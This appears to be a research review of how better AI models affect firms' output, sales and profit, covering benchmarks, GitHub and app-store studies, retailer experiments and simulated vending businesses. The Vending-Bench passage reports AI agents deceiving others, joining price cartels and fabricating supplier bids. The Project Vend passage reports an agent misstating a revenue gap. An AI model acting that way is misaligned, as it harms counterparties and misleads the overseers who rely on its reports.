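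A newer model does not always score higher on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, runs its own version of GDPval and reports the results as Elo ratings. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the firm's overall index but about 45 Elo points lower on the GDPval tasks. On the usual Elo scale, the newer model would win about 44% of direct comparisons. It took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for the older model, so it may have stopped too early. It gained about 90 points on a different test, which used projects lasting several weeks. A firm with many short office tasks that switched because of the overall index could have paid two and a half times as much per token for slightly worse documents.

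Wan and colleagues designed EconEvals to cover far more occupations than GDPval for much less money. They estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to write, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's. So far they have published results for 226 sets of questions and ten models, mostly cheaper ones. A language model judges whether each answer is better or worse than one from an older model, o3-mini. Within an occupation, the models' ranking matches GDPval's fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean the same order).

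EconEvals is most useful for showing where the choice of model matters. The ten models differed most on advising or instructing people, and least on checking and record-keeping. All three sets of questions about maintaining records, such as medical files or equipment inventories, were among the 20% of question sets with the smallest differences. This suggests that a consultancy has more reason than a warehouse office to try a better model. But the gaps might widen on harder record-keeping, because the test covers only chat answers, not agents or live company systems. It also leaves out the most expensive models.

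Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is the hardest of these tests. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed through Upwork, with a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. Many are visual, such as 3D models, animated advertisements and floor plans. Human reviewers compare the model's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

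When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By the summer of 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported pass rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better models do not account for all of the rise, because the test setup also changed. At first the agents had an hour per project, little relevant software and at most $30 of model use. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 shared that newer setup, so comparing them gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of upgrading. Fable 5 passed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 passed 20. Their budgets still differed, at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8, because Fable 5's tokens cost more.

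The Center also tried to replace its human reviewers with an automated judge. The judge's results matched people's on the earlier models the Center had used to tune it, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human reviewers did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape. A reviewer has to open the 3D file to catch that. The judge did rank the models in the right order, so a firm could use such a judge to choose between models, but not to estimate how much work the firm can safely hand over to them.

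The index leaves out projects that need direct contact with clients, physical labor, or a long wait to see whether the work succeeded. It therefore covers no customer service and little of what a law firm or an accounts department does. Even on the projects it covers, about five in six of Fable 5's attempts fall short, and a client needs someone competent to check the files to find out which ones. The automation rate does not count that person's time.

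## Does faster work become more finished output?

A firm that finishes one task sooner produces more only if the rest of the work keeps up. This is easiest to check in software, because developers leave a dated record of each stage on GitHub, the dominant site for storing and sharing code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines those records with Microsoft's internal data on who uses its coding tools to follow more than 100,000 developers through three generations of AI tools. The developers wrote far more code, but the amount of software they published rose much less.

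### From a line of code to a release

Demirer and colleagues divide the work into six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. A commit is a saved set of related changes with a short description. A pull request is one or more commits submitted for colleagues to review. Accepted changes build up in a project, and its owners periodically publish a release, a numbered version that other people can install. The release is the stage closest to finished output.

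Each generation of tools does more of this work than the last. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code, which arrived in early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which followed in May 2025, take an assigned task and return a pull request.

To estimate each tool's effect, the researchers ran an event study, which compares outcomes before and after a dated change. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who never visibly did. The partner had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier (or in the same week, for some tools) and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding eleven weeks. They required a pull request because people tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so a comparison with idle developers would overstate the tool's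 effect. They used the earlier year because by 2025 many developers with no visible AI use were probably using it privately, which would hide part of the effect. Those who did abstain may have been unusually inactive, which would exaggerate it.

Between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, autocomplete had raised commits by 36%, interactive agents by 109% and autonomous agents by 34%. Demirer and colleagues sum these effects to get cumulative gains of roughly 40%, 140% and 180% as each tool is added. The cumulative gain in releases is only 30%, with 10 points from autocomplete and 20 from interactive agents. Autonomous agents can't publish releases themselves. The totals combine results from different people in different years, so no single developer was observed making these gains.

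| Change per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +183% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +12% |

Demirer and colleagues included two placebos: Docker, a tool for packaging software so that it runs the same way on any machine, and GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features. If people adopt tools at the start of a busy period, the method will find an "effect" even for a tool that does nothing.

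The placebo results support the finding that AI raises commits. GitHub Pro subscribers made 14% more commits, which could be chance, and Docker adopters made 23% more, both far below the 109% for interactive agents. The placebos give less support for releases, where the increase was only 8 percentage points larger for interactive agents than for Docker, a difference within the margin of error. Autocomplete also had a smaller effect than Docker on files, pull requests and releases. Docker may itself help people ship software, so its figures are an upper limit on the bias. Even so, the evidence that AI raises commits is much stronger than the evidence that it raises releases.

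The result also depends on how the researchers count releases. For each week, they take the projects a developer has worked on in the past twelve weeks and count how many published a release. A developer who contributes to more projects therefore gets credit for more releases even if no project publishes more often, and users of interactive agents did contribute to more projects. But the count would miss a gain in the size of releases, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one that corrects a typo.

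All these figures average each developer's own percentage change, which gives occasional contributors as much weight as full-time professionals. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%, and the combined figure is the one that matters to a firm. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Releases did not rise among the tenth of developers who had the most releases before adoption.

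The change in releases also differed by tool. Releases rose 29% for adopters of Claude Code but only about 1% for adopters of Copilot's interactive agent. Adopters of OpenAI's Codex opened 62% more pull requests, but their releases stayed flat. Demirer and colleagues point out that Claude Code's early users may simply have been more skilled.

### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so the researchers also looked at app stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new apps on Google Play had been declining for years, but it recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase.

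Total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings (on Apple's store) or downloads (on Google Play and Chrome) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat on the two phone stores and kept falling on Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The share of new apps that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, but the number of new apps roughly doubled, so more apps than before probably found at least a small audience. The paper therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the extra apps did not even give people a better choice of niche products.

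The flat totals still matter for profit. If twice as many apps share the same number of downloads, the average app has half as many potential customers. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have more time to look for them, and the data can't separate these explanations. Three months is also a short time for a new product to catch on. App store data leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell directly to other businesses, where the gains might be quite different.

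### What happened when the model improved

The step from autocomplete to agents changed both the model and the software around it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of upgrading the model. Demirer and colleagues come closer by tracking developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, as Anthropic replaced the model behind the tool several times. Because the group stayed the same, later adopters could not distort the trend. The effect on commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the newest versions of Anthropic's top model. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025.

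Practice could also explain a rise, since these users had had the tool for months. To check this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted autocomplete in mid-2022 and whose model did not change until February 2023. Those developers showed an initial spike but no rise after it. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, more than practice, drove the increase among Claude Code users.

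This is unusually direct evidence of an upgrade effect in real work, but the comparison with autocomplete is weaker than it looks. Autocomplete users have little to learn beyond accepting or rejecting suggestions, whereas people can keep getting better at using an agent for months. Anthropic also kept improving Claude Code itself. And because the matched partners date from a year earlier, the estimated effect of Claude Code would include anything else that raised developers' output in late 2025. The arrival of Opus 4.1 brought no similar jump, so not every upgrade visibly helped.

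The analysis also covers only commits. Across the whole sample, interactive agents raised releases by about a fifth as much as they raised commits. If an upgrade followed the same pattern, a model that raised commits by 50% would raise releases by about 9%. Nobody has tested whether upgrades do follow it. The data on these developers stop about ten weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, and the effect of agents on releases builds up slowly, so the data could easily end too early to show an effect on releases.

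Other records from the same period show people using the tools more. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a study, conducted with Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, of developers at 500 companies that use Cursor. Weekly messages per user rose 44% between July 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the releases of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Simple requests grew by 22% and complex ones by 68%. Most of the growth in complex requests came in the last six weeks, perhaps because people needed time to discover what the models could do. Anthropic's February release of Opus 4.6 may also have contributed.

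The study had no comparison group, and Cursor, which published the summary, benefits when people use its product more. More importantly, messages to an agent are an input to the work. If a developer sends 44% more messages but ships nothing extra, the upgrade has only raised the firm's costs.

Epoch AI's analysis of Codex engineers is one stage closer to measuring finished output because it covers merged pull requests. In the last quarter of 2025, there were few days (1.0% of working days) on which core contributors produced code that would have taken more than 24 hours to write by hand. By the second quarter of 2026, the share was 8.2%. The timing fits the arrival of better models. However, other language models estimated the hours, and code that takes longer to write isn't necessarily more valuable.

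Firms already using AI may also gain less from the next tool. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied open-source projects that began accepting pull requests from agents, mostly between April and June 2025. Monthly commits rose 36% in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool and 4% in those where developers already used AI code editors (95% confidence interval −12% to +24%). The projects with earlier AI use were larger and more popular, so their reviews may have been slower anyway. The agents studied also predate Opus 4.5.

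### Why extra code adds so little

Economists call a stage that holds back the rest a weak link. How much it limits output depends on how easily one input can replace another, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is near zero, a team needs code and review in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra review. Plentiful code could make up for scarce review if σ were above 1.

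The effect can be worked out for two inputs, code (X) and the human effort at later stages (H). A standard production function combines them into output Y:

Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and a is a fixed weight.

Suppose a model multiplies the amount of code by A while human effort stays the same. Dividing the new output by the old gives

[s·A^ρ + (1 − s)]^(1/ρ).

Here s is the share of total cost that the firm originally spent on code, assuming it divided its spending sensibly between the two. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows. Even if code becomes free and unlimited, output therefore rises by at most the factor

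(1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

Demirer and colleagues derive the same limit. If code is half of the cost (s = 0.5) and σ is 0.5, output can at most double. At σ = 0.25, their estimate for software, output can rise by at most 26%.

Their full model has five steps between code and release, which implies an even lower limit. In the best fit, the work arriving from the previous stage has a weight of 0.75 at each step. Code's share of the final release is then 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 0.24, which limits the increase in releases to at most 9.5%. Autocomplete had already raised releases by 9.1%, so on these numbers a better model that only wrote more code would add less than half a percentage point. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, well above the limit. Demirer and colleagues attribute that kind of excess to agents also helping with later stages, such as preparing pull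 requests.

But the estimate of 0.25 is fragile. The researchers fitted it to the autocomplete results alone, and Docker adopters show a similar decline from lines of code to releases without any AI. So some of the pattern may come from busy periods or from how the stages are counted. The model also assumes work moves in one direction. A blog review with the same title as the paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), objects that "Software engineering is not a linear conveyor belt". A developer may write three versions of a feature to find out which to ship, and the two she discards are not wasted. Demirer and colleagues themselves call the production function highly stylized and the result suggestive.

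The assumption that human effort stays fixed matters even more for a firm. If half of a team's hours went into code and coding no longer takes any time, the team has twice as many hours for everything else. Moving people to the later stages would raise output to 1.26 × 2, or about 2.5, times its original level, instead of raising it by 26%. That assumes they are equally good at the later work, which not every programmer is. In an interview with Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer similarly suggests smaller teams, with the freed resources going to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

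### When the model takes over review

A better model can also speed up the step that limits output. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week but has only 40 hours for review, and each change takes four hours to check. It can ship ten changes a week, and would still ship ten if a model doubled the number written to 40. But if the model cuts a person's review time to two hours per change, by making fewer mistakes or doing the first round of checking, the team can ship 20 a week without writing code any faster.

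In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business software firm told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's records on 802 developers. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the engineers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

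AI may account for only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling came from a rise across all developers in early 2026, which better models or other changes at the company could have caused. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

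Review was the obvious bottleneck, because the number of pull requests across the company tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The firm coped by having software do more of the checking. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

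*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar shift in public code from 224 organizations. Humans reviewed pull requests made with AI less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers left about a third as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted work as they had on all pull requests in early 2024. Comments on work without AI had also fallen by more than half.

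At the software firm, at least, the lighter review caused no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old reviewing had caught few problems, in which case automating it removed an obstacle with little loss of quality.

It is too early to be sure. Counting undone changes catches only the faults that someone notices and decides to remove. The firm's bug fixes also grew faster than its new features, 2.6 times against 2.1 times at typical April 2026 levels of AI use, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, code complexity rose by about 35% after the projects started using agents, which would make later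 changes slower and more expensive. However, in projects that already used AI editors, complexity had begun to rise before they started using agents.

He and colleagues also tested whether AI users pulled further ahead of coworkers without AI after three Anthropic releases, and found no statistically significant effect. The estimates were an 18% gain after Sonnet 4.5, almost no change after Opus 4.5, and a 22% loss after Opus 4.6. An invented release date in August 2025 produced a "gain" of 10%, which shows how noisy the test is.

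This is compatible with the rise in commits that Demirer and colleagues found after Opus 4.5. Only 36 developers at the firm had a month without recorded AI use after Opus 4.6, and the logs don't record which model anyone used. The comparison between colleagues also cancels out any improvement that reached everyone in the same month, including better automated review. A comparison with developers from the year before would include that improvement, but also the effects of anything unrelated that changed at the same time.

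The firm spent little on tokens for the added pull requests. By April 2026 it was spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each active developer, up from $42 the previous July, or roughly $19 per pull request. That adds about 4% to the monthly cost of an engineer who costs $250,000 a year. But the records that He and colleagues received don't include releases or sales, so they can't show whether the extra pull requests gave customers anything they would pay for.

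## Have experiments measured revenue or profit directly?

A few experiments with AI have measured firms' sales, and one of them also measured profit. The experiments in ordinary firms estimate the effect of adopting AI, or compare firms that know more about where to use it with firms that know less. The evidence on how newer models affect earnings comes from simulated shops and one small real shop, where an AI agent makes nearly all the decisions.

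### Sales at an online retailer

Between September 2023 and June 2024, a large online retailer that sells across borders ran seven randomized experiments. Each added generative AI to one part of the business for some customers (or, in one case, some products) and kept prices and everything else the same. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analysed detailed sales data from five of the experiments. Two of the paper's five authors were consultants to the retailer and a third worked there.

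| Where the retailer added AI | What the comparison group got | Sample | Change in sales | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no help was available | 44,614 customers | +16.3% | +5% to +28% |
| Search queries | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | +2.9% | +0.1% to +5.7% |
| Product descriptions | The existing text, if any | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% | +0.4% to +3.7% |
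| Phone notifications | Messages written by staff | 13.7 million customers | +1.6% | −5% to +8% |
| Titles of Google ads | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5% | −12% to +3% |

The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors. All five results are effects of adopting AI, and their size depends heavily on what the AI replaced. The chatbot's 16.3% increase in sales is relative to no service at all. When the retailer tested the chatbot against human agents, it raised sales by only 3.7%, with an interval from −6% to +14%. A chatbot that passed unresolved questions to a person raised sales by 11.5% compared with human agents alone, though that interval just includes zero.

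Product descriptions show the same pattern. Among English-language products with fewer than 50 words of text, AI descriptions raised sales by 6.5%. Products that already had longer descriptions showed no significant gain. This suggests that upgrading to a newer model will raise sales less than adopting AI in the first place, because once an older model has filled in the missing text, a newer one can only improve the wording.

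The new ad titles may have lost sales because they were tidier. The model rewrote "2024 New Arrival Polarized Pitboss 2 Sunglasses Men" to begin "Men's Polarized Pitboss 2 Sunglasses", dropping "2024 New Arrival", the sort of phrase that shoppers notice. Ads with the new titles got fewer views and clicks. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of training on advertising data, a problem that a more capable general model would not necessarily fix.

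They estimate that the four uses with positive effects bring in between $4.63 and $5.18 in extra sales per customer a year. That total is rough. They leave out the ad titles because they think the retailer could easily improve them, but include the notifications, whose effect on sales could be zero. More than half of the total ($2.63) comes from search, which the retailer tested only in Arabic, Japanese and Polish. It chose those languages because its old translation system handled them badly, so customers who search in English or Spanish might gain less. They also assume that a typical customer asks the chatbot a question once every two months.

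### Which firms gained

Two experiments randomized whole businesses, which makes it possible to compare gains across firms, unlike sales data from one retailer. In both, some firms gained more than others.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a business assistant built on GPT-4 and measured the adoption effect on revenue and profit. The published version found no statistically significant average effect on either. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The gap between the two groups was more than 0.20 standard deviations.

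"No significant average effect" is consistent with a small average gain. If the two groups were equal in size, a loss of 10% and a gain of 15% would average to a gain of 2.5%, which a study of a few hundred small businesses could easily miss.

Otis and colleagues found that the two groups differed in which advice they followed, though they did not seem to differ in what they asked or what advice they got. For example, an assistant might suggest both a price cut and a new product line to a struggling shop. The owner might pick the price cut because it is easy, and then sell the same goods for less. A more capable model would help that owner only if it left out the price cut or steered her away from it. The experiment can't show whether newer models do this, because it tested only one assistant.

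The second experiment found a much larger effect. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) covers 515 start-ups in an online accelerator programme, all with access to frontier models and technical training. A randomly chosen 255 also attended weekly one-hour workshops about firms that had reorganized their work around AI, such as one that had automated all eight steps of collecting customers' payments. The other 260 attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The start-ups in the AI workshops found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others.

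Both groups had the same models, so the experiment measured the effect of learning where to use AI, not of adopting it or upgrading to a better model. If the result holds up, firms that haven't looked for new uses may gain more from looking for them than from the next model.

The 1.9 is probably imprecise, however. Kim and colleagues' abstract gives no margin of error, and Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* reports that only about a third of the start-ups had any revenue at the outset. The gains were also largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a few firms may account for much of the difference. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one start-up that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme. If firms in the comparison group earned $2,000 on average, a dozen start-ups like that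 one, out of 255, would be enough to produce the entire gap.

The plan that the researchers registered beforehand, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), had three main outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress (whether a firm had a product, customers, revenue and investment), and survival six months later. Revenue as a separate outcome was on a longer secondary list, and the more outcomes a list has, the more likely it is that at least one shows a big effect by luck.

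Buteau also mentions an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This is the same result in another form, because firms in the first group found 2.7 more uses on average, and a 26% increase compounded 2.7 times multiplies revenue by about 1.9. The 26% estimate is valid only if the workshops raised revenue solely by adding uses of AI. They may also have taught founders something about strategy that would have helped without AI.

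In both experiments, the largest gains in money were among the top businesses, whereas in Merali's trial the slowest translators saved the most time. This may be because a translator's task is fixed, while an entrepreneur has to choose what to do, and AI can speed up a bad choice as easily as a good one. But the two experiments identify the top businesses differently. In Kenya, businesses that were already doing well gained more. Among the start-ups, the highest earners after the workshops earned far more than the highest earners in the other group, and some of them, like the $40,000 firm, had started from zero.

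### Was the extra revenue profit?

Only the Kenyan study reports profit, and the average effect on profit was too small or too uncertain to detect. The other two studies leave out most costs.

At the retailer, the chatbot's 16.3% increase in sales comes to 27 cents per customer over two months. About 29,000 customers had access to it, so the extra sales totaled roughly $8,000. If the retailer keeps 20% of each sale after paying for the goods and delivery (an assumption, since Fang and colleagues don't observe its margins), that leaves $1,600, or 5.5 cents per customer, to pay for the model and the engineers. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra in late November 2026, 5.5 cents buys about 1,400 output tokens, enough for a short conversation. A cheaper model could give longer answers for the same money, and the engineers' time costs little per customer if the retailer offers the chatbot to millions.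 Still, the use with the biggest percentage gain could easily be one of the less profitable ones.

Product descriptions have better economics than the chatbot. The new text added only about one cent in sales per customer, but 2.4 million customers saw it, so extra sales came to about $25,000 in one week. The model writes each description once per language, and later visitors read it at no further cost, whereas every chatbot conversation incurs a new charge.

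Some of the other evidence points toward higher profit. Customers did not return more of what they bought, and in the product-description experiment, order returns fell by 3.9%. Fang and colleagues also found no significant drop in customers' other purchases, so the extra sales do not seem to have replaced sales of the retailer's other products. They couldn't check whether customers had just bought earlier than they otherwise would have.

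The two remaining experiments might affect costs more than sales. In one, AI agents took over disputes in which a customer asks the bank to reverse a payment, and the retailer won 15% more of them. In the other, AI translated live chats between customers and English-speaking human agents in the Philippines, and satisfaction rose by 5.2%. Native speakers of the customers' languages cost the retailer about three times as much as those agents. If translation lets the retailer avoid hiring native speakers, it could save more than any of the sales experiments gained. Both results are the retailer's own figures, without margins of error.

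Fang and colleagues point out that the retailer expanded from a handful of AI uses in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025, which they regard as consistent with returns above cost. The expansion is also consistent with managers expecting returns that haven't arrived yet.

The registered plan for the start-up experiment listed costs among the secondary outcomes, but the main results are about revenue. Buteau values the credits and partner tools that each start-up received at about $25,000. If a firm with $40,000 in revenue had used all of them and paid normal prices, it would have had $15,000 left before other expenses. The firms that found more uses for AI presumably used more of their credits, so the free credits exaggerate their results more than the comparison group's.

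Kim and colleagues report that firms in the workshop group wanted 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for labor did not change. The registered plan defines both measures by what founders expected to need. Founders who have just spent ten weeks learning how other companies run on few staff may well ask for less money than they turn out to need.

### The same shop with a newer model

None of these experiments compared two models. The closest thing to a direct test of how an upgrade affects money is a simulation by Andon Labs, an AI safety company. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the task, which is to run a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, bargains with suppliers (some of them dishonest), sets prices, pays a daily fee and handles refund requests. It starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged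 over five runs. Every model starts with the same business, so apart from luck, the difference between two models' scores is the effect of upgrading from one to the other, in dollars.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, finished with about $8,000, according to Futurism. In July, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, a record at the time, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. That is an increase of about 40% in five months. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Opus 4.8, from May, a step back in performance.

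Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, and even Opus 5 made less than a fifth of that. The cost of running the model also matters at this scale. TechFeed puts a run at 60 to 100 million tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, 100 million tokens would cost $800 if all were input and $4,000 if all were output. A buyer would have to subtract from the earnings any part of that cost the simulation doesn't already charge, and $4,000 is more than the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.

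Some of the profit came from conduct that a real firm couldn't risk. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, deceived others to raise their balances. It found no such deception by Opus 4.8, which still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. Its lower score may therefore partly reflect better behavior rather than weaker business sense. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids on the way to its record. A real supplier might ask to see the rival bid, and price cartels are illegal in most countries. A firm that used the benchmark to forecast profit would therefore include income that it would have to give up or might later lose to fines.

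A model's earnings and rank also depend on which models its rivals use. In a version where several agents sell at the same location, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished a July round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with $3,200. Opus 5 earned over a third less than it did alone and came second, though one round is too little to rank the top two.

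The larger obstacle to applying these results to ordinary firms is that the agent makes every decision in the simulation. A better choice of supplier raises profit immediately because nobody has to approve the order, and there are no staff to keep paying when the work takes less time. Most firms use a model for a small part of their work, so the first two or three links in the chain from capability to profit can fail in ways the simulation leaves out.

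### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real goods. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over chat, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the model only noted the request for later. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

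The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and by the end the shop had few loss-making weeks. Anthropic presented the phase partly as a test of whether more capable models had become better shopkeepers, but its *Project Vend* (2025) update lists many other changes. The agent got a customer database, a web browser, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the changes that helped most. The project added machines in New York and London, and an agent that designed merchandise. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, also grew tired of pressing for discounts.

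So the improvement can't be credited to the model upgrade alone. A stock list that shows the purchase price would probably have stopped Sonnet 3.7 from selling some of those cubes at a loss. To isolate the new model's contribution, Anthropic could have run the new setup with the old model in one of its locations for a few months.

One of the changes shows why it matters to measure money directly. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but the executive agent also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price rather than part of it. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite this agent. A manager who tracked only discounts would have called the change a success. The agents' own reports could also be wrong. In one message, the executive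 agent reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which understated the gap by about $64.

The setting limits what the shop's profits can show about other businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says its seven machines stood in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where many customers enjoy testing an agent. Futurism reported that at the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters were invited to try to make the agent fail, it started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke. That trial also used the newer setup, supplied by Anthropic. A change of customers can evidently affect a small shop's profit more than a new model does.

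### When suppliers charge per resolved case

Customer service would be a better place to test an upgrade, because a company can randomly assign cases to two models, as at the support desk described earlier. Some suppliers charge for each case their agent resolves, so their revenue depends directly on the resolution rate. But the customer-service experiments here didn't compare two models. The retailer tested its chatbot against no service and against people, and the Alibaba study compared workers with and without an agent.

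Even a careful comparison by a supplier would measure the supplier's revenue first. Suppose it charges $1 per resolved case and a new model costs it 10 cents more per case, resolved or not. The supplier breaks even only if the resolution rate rises by ten percentage points. Its client might gain from a rise of five points, if each extra resolved case saved $6 of staff time, but at that price the supplier would earn less by switching. A supplier may therefore keep the old model to protect its margin, and its choice would be poor evidence that the new one is no better.

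A supplier paid in this way also earns more if "resolved" is defined loosely. If the definition includes customers who give up and close the chat, a model that frustrates customers into leaving can score higher than one that solves their problem. The client can check for this by counting how many of those customers write again within a week and how many stop buying.

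## Who keeps the gain when output rises?

A better model can cut a firm's costs without changing its profit. The saving may go to customers through lower prices, to workers through higher pay or an easier day, and to the model's supplier through fees, with the firm's owners keeping what is left.

### Dividing a $4 saving

An invented firm sells a product for $100, and each unit costs $80 to make. A new model cuts that cost to $76.

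| Situation | Price | Unit cost | Earned per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| Only this firm has the model | $100 | $76 | $24 |
| Every rival has it, and the price falls by the full saving | $96 | $76 | $20 |
| The price holds, and the supplier charges $3 more a unit | $100 | $79 | $21 |
| The price holds, and staff win a raise worth $4 a unit | $100 | $80 | $20 |

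When every rival has the model, any of them can cut its price to $99, win customers from the others and still earn $23 a unit. The others have to follow. If a firm needs $20 a unit to cover rent, equipment and an ordinary return for its owners, the price cuts stop at $96.

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as lower prices. It is 100% at a price of $96 and zero at $100. The change in what the firm earns per unit is

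saving × (1 − pass-through) − extra fees − extra pay.

For example, if pass-through is 50% and the extra fee is $1, the firm keeps $1 of the $4. Workers can also take the gain as slack, as Suh and Oh's Korean respondents seem to have done, in which case the unit cost never falls to $76.

Pass-through is rarely complete when a market has few sellers. In a standard textbook model, *n* identical firms choose how much to produce and demand is a straight line. If all of them get the same saving, they pass on *n*/(*n* + 1) of it. A monopolist passes on half, and four firms pass on 80%. If four firms each save $4 a unit, the price falls by $3.20 and each keeps 80 cents a unit. If only one of the four has the new model, the price falls by 80 cents and that firm keeps $3.20 a unit, four times as much as when all four have it.

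Lower prices can also increase sales. If the firm goes from selling 1,000 units at $100 to selling 1,050 at $96, its total earnings rise from $20,000 to $21,000, even though it passes the full $4 saving on to customers. Its margin as a percentage of sales also rises, from 20% to 20.8%, because it earns the same $20 per unit on a lower price. So a slightly higher percentage margin doesn't prove that a firm kept any of the saving.

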